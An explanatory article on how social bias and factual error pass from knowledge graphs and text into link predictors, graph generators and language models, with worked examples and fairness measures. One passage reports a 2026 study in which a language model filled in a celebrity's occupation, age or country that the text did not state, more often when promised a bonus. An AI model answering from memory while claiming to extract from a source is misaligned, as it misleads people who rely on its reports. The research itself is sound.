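# Inherited bias and factual error in knowledge generated by learned models

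## Knowledge graphs, learned models and two kinds of fault

Computer programs that have learned from existing facts or text can produce new statements of fact. Some fill gaps in databases, some generate small databases, and some write encyclopedia articles. Faults in the material they learned from can pass into what they produce. Researchers worry about two faults, social bias and factual error. Social bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how members of social groups are represented or predicted. A factual error is a statement that is false of the world, whether the program copied it or generated it. Both are easiest to study in knowledge graphs, which store facts in a form that people can count.

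*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. Its nodes stand for things and its edges for the relations between them. Each edge is one fact, written as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist). The term dates from at least 1972, but its present use began in 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Volunteers build some open graphs, such as Wikidata, and many large companies keep private ones. Search engines use them daily. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a search for "dylan protest songs", which returns a list of songs because the engine can look up Bob Dylan in a knowledge graph.

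A triple can express a simple statement, such as that Santiago is the capital of Chile, but not a general one, such as that all capitals are cities. Hogan and colleagues explain that general statements require rules or an ontology, the hand-written scheme that defines which kinds of things and relations the graph may contain. It follows from these two statements that Santiago is a city, even though nobody entered that fact. An ontology can also help catch mistakes. In an example from Weikum and colleagues, a new entry lists Jeff Bezos as a Grammy winner. The store lists him as a businessperson and company founder, with no link to music, so a rule that any person who wins a Grammy must be a musician marks the entry as a probable error. People can read the rule and dispute it if they think it is wrong.

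Every large knowledge graph has gaps. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a comparison of models that fill them, describes two conventions for interpreting them. Under the closed-world assumption, any triple missing from the graph counts as false, while under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown. For example, if a graph has no triple for where Sarah lives, the claim that she lives in Germany is false under the first assumption and unknown under the second. The choice matters for people whom a graph covers poorly, because the closed-world assumption implies that any achievements missing from the graph never happened.

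Link prediction means guessing which missing triples are likely to be true. Usually, a program receives a head and a relation, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, ?), and ranks every possible tail.

### Three kinds of model

Most link predictors are embedding models. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a thing or a relation, and the model learns these numbers from the triples it already has. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) describes predicting new facts from observed ones as the typical use of such models. In TransE, a simple and much-studied model, training adjusts the numbers until head plus relation is close to tail for the known triples. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, if Marie Curie is (1, 3) and the relation "occupation" is (2, −1), their sum is (3, 2). The model therefore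 ranks an occupation at (3, 2.1) above one at (0, 5), without using any rule that a person could read.

Embedding models score each triple separately, but some facts need several triples at once. Thanapalasingam, Vozikis and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Models for Knowledge Graph Generation*, use the example of Barack Obama's presidency from 2009 to 2017. To record it, a graph needs a person, an office, a start year and an end year, and the start must not come after the end. A program that judges the triples one by one can accept two years that are each plausible but in the wrong order. A generative graph model instead learns a probability distribution over whole graphs and samples new graphs from it. ARK, the model in that paper, generates a graph piece by piece. It has no built-in rules about dates or types and learns such regularities from examples. *From topology learning to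 graph generation* (2026) notes that a model that learns properties from samples makes valid graphs likely but does not guarantee them, whereas some other methods restrict every output to a set of graphs the user has specified.

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It contains no list of facts, but people ask it factual questions anyway. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the definition of a US statistic, such as the unemployment rate, and asked which group had the highest or lowest figure. Researchers can also have a language model write its answers as triples or whole articles. Language models can make more kinds of error than the graph models. ARK recombines items from a fixed vocabulary, so it can give a real person the wrong job, whereas a language model can also invent the person.

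### Factual and fair

Social bias and factual error often occur together, but they are different faults. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of research on social bias in knowledge graphs, illustrates the difference with a graph in which all the US presidents are men. Every triple is true, but statistical inference from the graph would lead to the prediction that people of other genders cannot or will not become president. The claim that they cannot is false, because US law does not reserve the office for men. The prediction is also unfair to people of other genders who might hold the office.

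The problem begins with generalizing from individual statements. "Each president so far has been a man" correctly summarizes the record, but the record doesn't support "A president must be a man", which has the form of an ontology rule. Predicting that another man will be president may be a sensible forecast from the available data. But once somebody adds a link predictor's output to a graph, it becomes a triple with the same standing as the facts around it.

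Kraft and Usbeck say they want inference to rest on the world as it should be, not only as it is. This is reasonable advice about what to infer, but it would be a mistake to apply it to what a graph records, because output can be even-handed and false. Huang and colleagues recount that in February 2024 users found Google's image generator Gemini producing black Vikings and Asian Nazis that nobody had asked for, and that Google suspended the service. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) adds a textual example, in which Anthropic's model Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

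They distinguish between descriptive and normative questions. A descriptive question concerns the world as it is, such as which groups were overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020. A normative question concerns the world as it should be, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit management analysts from some group. A prompt like "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Most testing has ignored this distinction. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognize a relevant group difference but apply the easier rule of equal treatment instead. Having models identify the difference before deciding improved results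 across four benchmarks and ten models.

Filling in a missing occupation in a knowledge graph means answering a descriptive question about one person. The answer depends on that person's life, and statistics about the person's group are at best weak evidence for it. Huang and colleagues base their test on this distinction between groups and individuals. Their objective questions are about group statistics and have right answers. Their subjective questions describe a situation, such as a security guard judging which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a shoplifting incident. For these, they want answers that lean toward no group, which is a value judgment they state openly.

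They also prove that accuracy and evenness limit each other. Suppose each question has *k* options and a model answers a share *a* of them correctly. Measure evenness by the entropy of its answers, scaled so that 0 means always naming the same group for a given question and 1 means naming all groups equally often. Evenness can then be at most

−[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k.

With two options, the maximum evenness is 1 at an accuracy of 0.5, about 0.72 at an accuracy of 0.8, and 0 at perfect accuracy. This bound applies within one set of questions, so a model can still be accurate about groups and even-handed about individuals.

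A factual error such as a wrong birth year involves no social bias if such errors are equally common across groups. If they are more common for some groups than for others, the pattern is a social bias. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a system that makes both kinds of fault, because it misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers at a disproportionate rate.

### Harms of allocation and of representation

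If a university relied on that system to find candidates, women would lose chances at jobs. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, call this an allocational harm, which occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm occurs when a system shows some groups in a less favorable light, demeans them, or fails to recognize that they exist. The computer scientists also suffer representational harm, even if no employer looks them up.

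Researchers tend to cite allocational harms, such as the loss of jobs or credit, without measuring them. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Many papers justified studying stereotypes by pointing to imagined effects on hiring. Blodgett and colleagues think this is unnecessary because they consider representational harm a harm in its own right. To show that a knowledge graph causes allocational harm, researchers have to trace its facts to a decision that someone makes. A graph that omits most female scientists misrepresents them even if nobody uses it to make a decision.

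*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harm by its effect, the further cementing of a harmful social hierarchy. It counts "Women are terrible at math" as a stereotype but not "Sally is terrible at math", because the second sentence is about one individual, not a group. In FairPrism, an earlier dataset of annotated examples, the Sally sentence is also rated as stereotyping, though less so. If Corvi and colleagues are right, the triple (Sally, occupation, nurse) cannot stereotype anyone by itself. An inspector who checked triples one at a time could then approve every one and miss the bias, which would appear only in the pattern across many people.

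### The concern, and an invented graph

In their ethics statement for ARK, Thanapalasingam and colleagues write that their training data may contain societal biases and factual errors, that these could propagate into generated graphs, and that the models may also amplify the biases. They add that a generated triple can be false without breaking any rule, since the model learns logical regularities and does not check facts. The triple (Marie Curie, birthplace, Vienna) would be an example, because Curie was a person and people have birthplaces, but she was born in Warsaw. These generators are usually scored on semantic validity, the share of generated graphs that satisfy a stated list of rules, and a graph containing this triple could pass.

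As future work, Thanapalasingam and colleagues propose making the learned rules explicit. An implicit constraint is a regularity that a model's outputs follow although nobody wrote it down. It becomes an explicit rule when it is written as a readable if-then statement. They think explicit rules would help people identify and mitigate undesired constraints that stem from biased data. Both the warning and the remedy are conjectures in the paper, whose main measures are validity, novelty and compression. None of these would detect an inherited bias.

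A small invented graph illustrates the conjectures. It contains 100 people, 80 men and 20 women, each with one recorded gender and one recorded occupation.

| | Engineer | Nurse | Other occupations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 | 4 | 40 (ten occupations, 4 men in each) | 80 |
| Women | 4 | 8 | 8 (each woman in a different one) | 20 |

If all 200 triples are true, the graph contains no factual error, but it is far from balanced. Men hold 36 of the 40 engineering jobs, or 90 percent. This is partly because the graph has four times as many men as women, and partly because 45 percent of the men are engineers, compared with 20 percent of the women. If the graph had equal numbers of men and women and these rates stayed the same, men would make up 69 percent of the engineers.

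Women are 8 of the 12 nurses, or 67 percent, which looks like a milder skew than the one in engineering. But 40 percent of the women are nurses, compared with 5 percent of the men. At those rates, women would make up 89 percent of the nurses if the graph had equal numbers of women and men. The shortage of women therefore exaggerates the link between men and engineering and partly hides the stronger link between women and nursing.

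## How bias and error enter the data

Real knowledge graphs have imbalances like those in the invented graph, although nobody puts them there on purpose. Some come from the people who enter the facts and the sources they use, and others from the ontology or from software that extracts facts from text. A model trained on the graph is usually given only the triples, without information about how each one got there.

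### Contributors and coverage

Wikidata relies on volunteers and the bots they run. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers on gaps in its content in *Filling in the Blanks?*. They report that few editors work across the whole graph. Most keep to the subjects that interest them and tend to edit in their own language. Wikidata also takes much of its content from Wikipedia, as does DBpedia, a graph that software extracts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles. Kraft and Usbeck point out that most of Wikipedia's authors are white men.

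In August 2026, Kronk (2026) downloaded the records of 6.5 million people for *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. Women made up 28.7 percent of those with a stated gender. Kraft and Usbeck's 2022 survey reported 70 percent men and 20 percent women, with no stated gender for most of the rest, so women were then about 22 percent of those with a stated gender. Kronk's download probably left out millions of people, because *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* (Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer, 2021) found 9.0 million in a March 2021 copy of Wikidata. The share of women among the missing people could be different, so the actual rise may be smaller than these figures suggest.

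The skew varies greatly by occupation. In Kronk's data, women are 11 percent of physicists, 15 percent of computer scientists and 81 percent of nurses. Much of this must come from the professions themselves. Ripoll and colleagues separate gaps that Wikidata's editors create from gaps that they inherit from society or from their sources, and they think the gender gap is largely inherited. By contrast, one study in their review found about four times as many statements about Western artists as about non-Western ones, and nine times as many about Western artworks, which is out of proportion to the number or notability of the artists. Editors could close that gap by adding statements. Adding missing female physicists would narrow the gender gap in physics, but it wouldn't remove the part that exists because few women worked in the field in earlier centuries.

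The data is at least as uneven by geography as by gender. Western Europe and North America have 14 percent of the world's population but about 53 percent of the citizenship statements that Kronk counted, and only 38 percent of people in the data had such a statement. Of the birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.5 percent were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Kronk could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,000 people, in many cases because Wikidata lacks the coordinates, and many of these places are likely to be villages. If all of them were rural, the rural share would rise to about 24 percent.

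In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, Janowicz, Yan and colleagues compared the locations of more than a million DBpedia entities with population density. The two matched closely in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but not in large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. The entities came from DBpedia's English edition, but other language editions showed much the same pattern.

Researchers usually train link predictors on smaller extracts of a graph, which can be more skewed than the whole. Radstok and colleagues examined two popular extracts. Wikidata12k had 4,905 men and 717 women, making women 13 percent of the people in it. In DBP15k, an extract from DBpedia, women were 14 percent of the people and only 6 of the 222 scientists.

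Contributors can also disagree about facts. For *Implicit Bias in Crowdsourced Knowledge Graphs*, Demartini (2019) paid crowd workers to check controversial statements, including whether Catalonia is part of Spain, and their answers differed widely. The study also recorded which search engine each worker used and how high the page that decided their answer ranked in the results. Kraft and Usbeck see this as a bias that goes beyond unconscious attitudes, because the media people follow and the debates around them affect what they accept as true. Demartini proposes entering both answers in the graph, each with a note of how much support it has. A human reader could then see the dispute, but a model trained on bare triples would not receive the notes. The level of support also depends on who happens to contribute.

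### What people write down

People tend to mention what strikes them as unusual, so hardly anyone writes that a banana is yellow. Kraft and Usbeck call this reporting bias. Because of it, how often a fact appears in text is a poor guide to how common it is in the world.

Wikidata's records of sexual orientation show how large the distortion can be. In Kronk's data, only 0.23 percent of people have a statement about their orientation, and 75.5 percent of those statements give an orientation other than heterosexual. International surveys find that about 88 percent of people are heterosexual. Editors evidently leave heterosexuality unstated because they take it for granted. Treating missing statements as "heterosexual" overestimates the heterosexual share at above 99 percent, while counting only existing statements underestimates it at 24.5 percent.

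Surprising frequencies can have causes other than reporting bias. Radstok and colleagues found that the most common occupation in Wikidata was researcher, at 20 percent, although only about 2 percent of Americans have a doctorate. Kraft and Usbeck attribute this to reporting bias, while Radstok and colleagues say contributors imported the researchers from academic papers. The second explanation seems better, since researchers are not especially unusual people and lists of their names are easy to copy. An encyclopedia also covers notable people by design, so Radstok and colleagues argue that the problem is less the number of scholars than how many of them are white men at Western universities.

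Reporting can also differ by group. Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, collected Wikipedia sentences that state a person's spouse, occupation, birth date or birthplace. Marriage made up a larger share of these sentences in articles about women, and occupation made up a larger share in articles about men. Even software that extracted these facts without error would produce a graph that overrepresents wives and underrepresents female engineers.

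### Choices in the ontology

Whoever writes an ontology decides what can be recorded. Keet (2021), in *An Exploration into Cognitive Bias in Ontologies*, gives the example of a company that insures its employees' spouses. The ontology needs a relation linking an employee to a spouse, and its writer must decide whether to add a rule that an employee has at most one. In some countries this rule is the law, but in others it would make some valid marriages impossible to record. In another of Keet's examples, an ontology of terrorism has the classes "terrorist" and "terrorist group", while one of cyberterrorism has "insiders" and "protestors", so the same person could be labelled quite differently depending on which ontology is used.

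Keet also compared three ontologies that different groups wrote in 2020 for COVID-19 data. COVoc, which was for organizing scientific papers, included "male" as its only biological sex, although papers on women and COVID-19 had been appearing since March of that year. CODO, which was for patient data, had two genders. The only infected family member it linked to exposure was a spouse, so a grandparent or a live-in domestic worker did not count. Keet allows that the developers may have omitted some of these categories only because they ran out of time. But a person who cannot find the right category either leaves the fact out or picks the nearest one.

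An ontology can also generate factual errors from correct entries. CIDO, for example, defined COVID-19 drugs as treatments for the disease, but mistakenly made "experimental drug in clinical trial" a subclass of "COVID-19 drug". Trial records accurately listed hydroxychloroquine as being in clinical trials at the time. Because members of a subclass also belong to the class above, a query for all COVID-19 drugs would return hydroxychloroquine, although no country had approved it to treat COVID-19.

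For an ontology meant to serve the whole world, Keet recommends the most permissive rule, leaving stricter ones to individual databases. This avoids excluding valid marriages, but a graph that accepts any number of spouses will also accept a second spouse entered by mistake.

### Extracting facts from text

Much of the content of large graphs comes from software that reads text. Typically one program finds the names in a sentence, a step called named entity recognition, and another identifies how the named things are related. If the first program does not recognize a person's name as such, no fact about that person will enter the graph.

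Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested five named entity recognition models on the names in 139 years of US baby-name records. They inserted each name into nine templates, such as "[name] is a person" and "[name] is going to school". With "[name] is a person", the error rate weighted by name popularity was higher for female names in all five models. The models almost always labeled "Charlotte" as a place, though it was the eighth most popular name for girls in 2018. Names such as Charlotte, Victoria and Madison are ambiguous on their own, but the words "is a person" should have been enough for the models to label them correctly.

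A likely reason is that female names are underrepresented in the training data. Girls' names are more varied than boys' names, and 62 percent of the distinct names in the records were female, compared with only 42 percent in two widely used training sets. Updating the software sometimes made the errors worse. When one of the models, from the spaCy toolkit, moved from version 2.0 to 2.1, its error rate rose, on average twice as much for female names as for male ones.

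*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) tested systems on sentences containing names associated with different ethnic groups. Kraft and Usbeck report that accuracy across these systems was lower on average for non-white names. In the training data, the tested white male names occurred 148 times (51 of these were "Paul"), the Black male names 18 times, and the Black female names not at all.

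For the next step, finding relations, Gaut and colleagues built WikiGenderBias, a dataset of about 45,000 sentences. To label that many, they assumed that a sentence states a marriage if it appears in one person's article and mentions someone DBpedia records as that person's spouse. This is often wrong, so they had people check the test sentences. They then trained OpenNRE, a popular open-source extractor. It found marriages more reliably in articles about men. For every 1,000 sentences that stated a marriage, the main version found about 58 more in men's articles than in women's. The gaps for birth dates and birthplaces were much smaller. The marriage gap is odd because marriage takes up a larger share of the sentences about women. Gaut and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences in how Wikipedia describes men's and women's marriages, but they did not test this.

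They tried three corrections. Downsampling discards sentences about men until both genders have about the same number, which here cut the training sentences about men from 27,048 to 9,465. Data augmentation adds a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped. The third adjusts the word embeddings to remove a gender component. The table gives the overall F1 score, which combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of available facts the model finds, and the average difference in F1 between men and women.

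| Correction | F1 (higher is better) | Gender gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.016 |
| Downsampling | 0.860 | 0.010 |
| Data augmentation | 0.866 | 0.026 |
| Adjusted word embeddings | 0.902 | 0.016 |
| Downsampling and adjusted embeddings | 0.872 | 0.009 |

Of the three methods, only downsampling narrowed the gap. The table shows a small drop in performance, although Kraft and Usbeck write that there was none. Adjusting the embeddings as well recovered almost half of that drop. Even with downsampling, a noticeable gap remained for occupation, the relation most relevant to stereotypes about work. Augmentation widened the average gap. Gaut and colleagues think it may have introduced artificial patterns that the extractor then learned.

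An extractor can also rely on the names themselves. Kraft and Usbeck describe a 2021 experiment in which extractors that use BERT, an earlier language model, did better when given only the two names than when given only the rest of the sentence. In effect, the extractors predicted the relation partly from who the people were.

Current language models know far more about famous people, so they have more to guess from. For *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures. In October 2026, they asked three models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. Labeling is a different task from writing triples, but both require the model to keep to the text. When a text contradicted what a model knew, for instance by describing a celebrity's namesake as a plumber in Winnipeg,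 none of the models ever answered from memory.

The outcome was different when the text gave no information about occupation, age or country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not determine them. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percent of the time, the age bracket 15 percent and the country 7 percent. For a sentence about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, it listed her occupation as entertainer. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the figure for occupation to 29 percent. Hiding the name reduced it to zero, as did a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name.

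The fault is hard to notice because 98.6 percent of these answers were true of the celebrity, so a check against Wikidata would confirm them. But a graph built this way would cite texts that do not contain the facts, and it would attach a celebrity's occupation to anyone with the same name. It would also help most with well-known people, for whom help is least needed. The effect on occupation was 31 points for figures with lasting public attention, 7 points for those with a single month of fame, and zero for the few whom the model did not recognize.

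All three models sometimes guessed a person's gender from a name alone. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about a third of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 14 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 7 percent. Even an extractor that keeps strictly to its source text will copy any false statement in it, including those in the growing amount of text that language models write.

### Errors and consistency checks

Suspicious facts are easier to count than false ones. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about six million violations of Wikidata's type constraints, which specify the kinds of things a relation may connect. Many of the flagged facts are true, because the constraints are incomplete. For example, Wikidata flags the statement that an animal called Max has *The Mask* as a notable work, because the constraint accepts humans and animal actors but Max is listed under the broader class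 "individual animal".

Some errors are in the classes themselves. Wikidata has no formal ontology, and volunteers extend its hierarchy piecemeal. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) links Wikidata's loose editorial policy to classification errors and overly general subclass links. Peng and colleagues report that in May 2026 a chain of these links led from "film" up to "condition". They had three language models vote on each subclass link, simplified the constraints, and then removed every fact that did not fit. This removed about 7 percent of the 450 million facts they started with.

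That 7 percent isn't an error rate either, because it includes true facts about things whose type is missing or wrong. If people with sparse records lack a type more often than famous people do, this kind of cleaning will remove a larger share of the few facts the graph has about them. Peng and colleagues' evaluation does not cover this.

Constraints can do more than check types. Weikum and colleagues list rules that limit a Grammy category to one winner a year, and rules that two classes, such as songs and albums, share no members. SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data, lets people write such rules and list the entries that break them. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) reports, for example, that somebody had made "linguistic rights activist" a subclass of "social movement". A rule that nothing can be both a person and a social movement exposes the error, and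 deleting one link fixes it.

But such checks miss plausible false entries, like a wrong birthplace for Marie Curie. They also miss imbalances. Women make up 11 percent of the physicists in Wikidata, which violates no type constraint, and a graph with no female physicists would also pass.

Errors that pass the checks can spread quickly. On June 27, 2018, a Wikidata user's script for copying facts from Wikipedia recorded the comic-book writer Stan Lee as dead. He was alive, but a date of death is a normal entry in a person's record. Radstok and colleagues report that Google's and Apple's assistants were announcing his death in early July, probably because of this entry. Other users corrected the entry, which set off an edit war so severe that Wikidata temporarily locked the page.

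Fixing an error once may not be enough. Later that year, the same user's script caused Google to start listing Omar Khadr, a former Guantanamo Bay detainee, in its results for "Canadian soldiers". The mistake came back twice over several months, until Google changed its own knowledge graph by hand.

Deliberate damage is a smaller problem on Wikidata than on Wikipedia, according to *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, and software helps patrollers find it. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a 2016 detector that used 47 features of an edit and the user who made it. Outdated facts are harder to catch this way because there is no suspicious edit to examine. Ripoll and colleagues attribute some inaccuracies to a lack of editing in particular languages. Lee and Khadr were famous enough for people to notice and complain. A wrong entry about someone few people look up, in a language with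 few editors, could stay in the graph much longer.

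## How link predictors turn skewed facts into predictions

A link predictor trained on Wikidata learns from skewed, missing and mistaken entries as if they were a plain record of the world.

### How training positions people

TransE commonly scores a triple as minus the distance from head plus relation to tail, so a perfect match gets 0 and worse matches get lower scores. DistMult, another widely used model, multiplies the first numbers of head, relation and tail together, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. In an invented example, a person is (1, 2), the relation "occupation" is (3, 1), engineer is (2, 1) and nurse is (1, 2). Engineer scores 1×3×2 + 2×1×1 = 8 and nurse scores 1×3×1 + 2×1×2 = 7, so DistMult ranks engineer first. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so DistMult gives (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, birthplace,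 Marie Curie) the same score. ComplEx, a variant that uses complex numbers, can give them different scores.

All these models learn by comparing true triples with corrupted ones. For each true triple, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist), the training program replaces the head or the tail at random to make corrupted triples, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, jockey). It then adjusts the model's numbers so that the true triple scores higher than the corrupted ones. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, used 1,000 corrupted triples for each true one. Some corrupted triples may happen to be true, but training in effect adopts the closed-world assumption, which treats any unrecorded fact as false. If a female engineer has no recorded occupation, the triple that lists her as an engineer can turn up among the corrupted ones, and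 training then lowers its score.

Gender affects predictions about work because a single embedding has to fit all of a person's triples. In TransE, the gender triples pull all men towards one region, from which adding "gender" leads to "male". The occupation triples pull all engineers towards another region, from which adding "occupation" leads to "engineer". If most engineers are men, the triples pull many people towards both regions, so the regions tend to move closer together. A man with no recorded occupation can then end up near the engineers because of his gender triple. In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) are concerned that the numbers used to predict a person's gender also influence the model's score for whether that person is a banker. They do not object to the gender prediction itself. A predictor based on readable rules might contain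 a rule about men and banking that an inspector could find, but the embedding model has no such rule.

### The nudge measure

One way to look for such an influence is to compare a man's scores with a woman's. In their 2019 paper, Fisher and colleagues subtracted Michelle Obama's score for each profession in Wikidata from Barack Obama's. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female professions, although the graph had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Donald and Melania Trump produced almost entirely different lists, so the results depended mostly on the particular people.

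Their own measure compares each person with a slightly altered copy of the same person. It starts with the difference between two scores:

*m* = score(person, gender, male) − score(person, gender, female)

The next step moves the person's embedding a small distance in the direction that increases *m* fastest, while everything else stays fixed. The last step records how much each occupation's score changes. Averaging these changes over everyone in the graph gives one number per occupation, which is positive if moving towards "male" raised its score on average.

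Suppose a person is at (0, 0), the relation "occupation" is (1, 0), engineer is at (1, 1) and nurse is at (1, −1). Person plus relation is (1, 0), which is 1 away from both occupations, so each scores −1. The nudge changes only the part of the person's embedding that encodes gender. If "male" lies above "female" in this space, the nudge moves the person up, say by (0, 0.2). Person plus relation is then (1, 0.2), which is 0.8 from engineer and 1.2 from nurse, so engineer's score rises to −0.8 and nurse's falls to −1.2.

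When TransE was used on Wikidata, the occupations that gained most from a nudge towards "male" included banker, engineer and racing driver, while a nudge towards "female" favored nurse, homekeeper and activist. Some of the listed occupations, such as baritone and nun, are gendered more or less by definition, and Fisher and colleagues leave users to decide which links are acceptable. They also tested ComplEx on three million entities from Freebase, an older open graph. The model linked detectives, gangsters and statisticians with men, and nurses, socialites and flight attendants with women.

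Most of these results follow the counts in the data. Wikidata had 27,333 male engineers and 1,124 female ones, for example. But banker had a higher male score than priest, although men outnumbered women by only 24 to 1 among bankers and by 81 to 1 among priests. Fisher and colleagues could not explain this. They were also surprised that the model linked publishers with Jewish people rather than African Americans, because the graph had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. They present this link as a bias that counting would miss, but comparing rates would have revealed and explained it. Wikidata listed only 1,588 people as Jewish by ethnicity and 16,280 as African American, so publishers were about nine times as common among the Jewish people.

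The measure gives the direction in which an occupation leans, but not how often the lean is large enough to change a prediction. In both models that Fisher and colleagues tested, a person's score for an occupation is a linear function of that person's numbers. The nudge changes the score by the same amount for everyone, so averaging over millions of people adds no information.

The rankings also depend heavily on the model. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) applied the measure to Wikidata's records of people from 13 countries and regions. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, TransE's and ComplEx's lists of the 20 most male occupations had none in common, and neither did their lists of the 20 most female. The two models' lists of the 80 most male occupations in the United States overlapped by 1 percent, while random lists of 80 from the country's 1,886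 occupations would overlap by about 2 percent. Kenya's lists of 80 male occupations overlapped by 70 percent, but random lists would overlap by about 67 percent because Kenya had only 100 occupations.

Rare occupations may explain some of this. Fisher and colleagues left out professions with fewer than 20 people, while Das and colleagues required only one man and one woman per profession. Still, a ranking from a single model is weak evidence about the graph.

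### Keeping only the top prediction

A skew in the scores can grow much larger when a program keeps only the highest-ranked answer. In the invented graph from earlier, 45 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women are engineers. Suppose a program has learned these rates exactly and must predict the occupations of 80 new men and 20 new women, knowing only their gender. The most likely occupation is engineer for each man, at 45 percent, and nurse for each woman, at 40 percent. The program therefore labels every man an engineer and every woman a nurse. The share of engineers rises from 45 to 100 percent among men and falls from 20 percent to zero among women, even though the program learned every rate correctly.

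This is also the program's most accurate strategy. If the new people resemble the old ones, it will predict the occupations of 44 of them correctly, 36 men and 8 women. Drawing each occupation at random according to the learned rates would preserve the original percentages on average, but only 23 predictions would be correct. Generative models draw at random, though a temperature setting can make them favour the most likely outcomes.

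Real link predictors use more information than gender, so they may well give the right answer for a woman whose record includes an engineering degree and an engineering prize. The effect should be strongest for people with few other triples, whom the graph already covers poorly.

### Rival measures of fairness

Several measures compare the predictions themselves. Demographic parity requires a program to predict an occupation equally often for men and women. Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of those predictions that are right. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, the share of actual engineers whom the program identifies. The table shows these measures for three programs that predict who is an engineer in the invented graph. Each cell gives the figure for men, then women.

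| Program | Predicted to be engineers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 45%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Predicts "engineer" for everyone | 100%, 100% | 45%, 20% | 100%, 100% |
| Picks the likeliest occupation for each gender | 100%, 0% | 45%, undefined | 100%, 0% |

The program that is always right fails demographic parity and passes predictive parity, while the one that gives everybody the same answer does the opposite. Both programs pass equal opportunity.

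Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, found similar disagreements in real data. They embedded a Freebase extract with four methods and measured bias in predicted professions by gender, nationality and language. Nationality was the largest source of bias for all four methods under both demographic parity and a second measure. Under the nudge measure, the largest source was instead gender for TransE and DistMult, and language for ComplEx and RotatE, a relative of TransE. Keidar and colleagues call their second measure predictive parity and say it compares precision, but their formula compares recall, which makes it equal opportunity.

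In a Wikidata extract, the position that someone plays on a team scored worst on demographic parity. This is hardly a fault, since playing as a goalkeeper is excellent evidence of a person's occupation. Given names also scored fairly badly, and Keidar and colleagues suggest that users might remove their influence because a name should not normally affect a person's job. A name can also act as a proxy for a protected attribute that it correlates with, such as gender.

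Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, argue that demographic parity is unsuited to rankings, the usual output of link prediction. They also criticize a common test that compares predicted links within groups to those between groups. This test counts links between two men together with links between two women, so a surplus of one can hide a shortage of the other.

The nudge measure needs access to a model's embeddings. In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) used only each model's top answers, which let them compare very different models. They trained three graph-only models on three million Wikidata facts about people, along with two versions of SimKGC, which adds a language model that reads a description of each person. They concluded that SimKGC was more biased, but their figures are ambiguous. Averaged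 over nine occupation categories, the basic version of SimKGC had higher precision for men (49 percent, compared with 45 percent for women) but higher recall for women (41 percent, compared with 32 percent for men). The graph-only models had smaller gaps in precision, but their precision was only about 4 percent for both genders.

The third comparison was the share of men and women among the people predicted to have each occupation. SimKGC had the largest gap, with 79 percent men and 21 percent women. But 85 percent of the people in the test were men, so a program that ignored gender would have produced a larger gap, of about 70 points. Every model in the study predicted a higher share of women than the data contained. For poets, the more accurate version of SimKGC predicted 40 percent women, compared with 25 percent in the data.

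The amplification in the invented graph therefore didn't show up in this test. The test was small, with only 149 occupation facts about women. SimKGC also used descriptions from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which usually state the person's occupation, so it may often have taken the answer from the text instead of inferring it.

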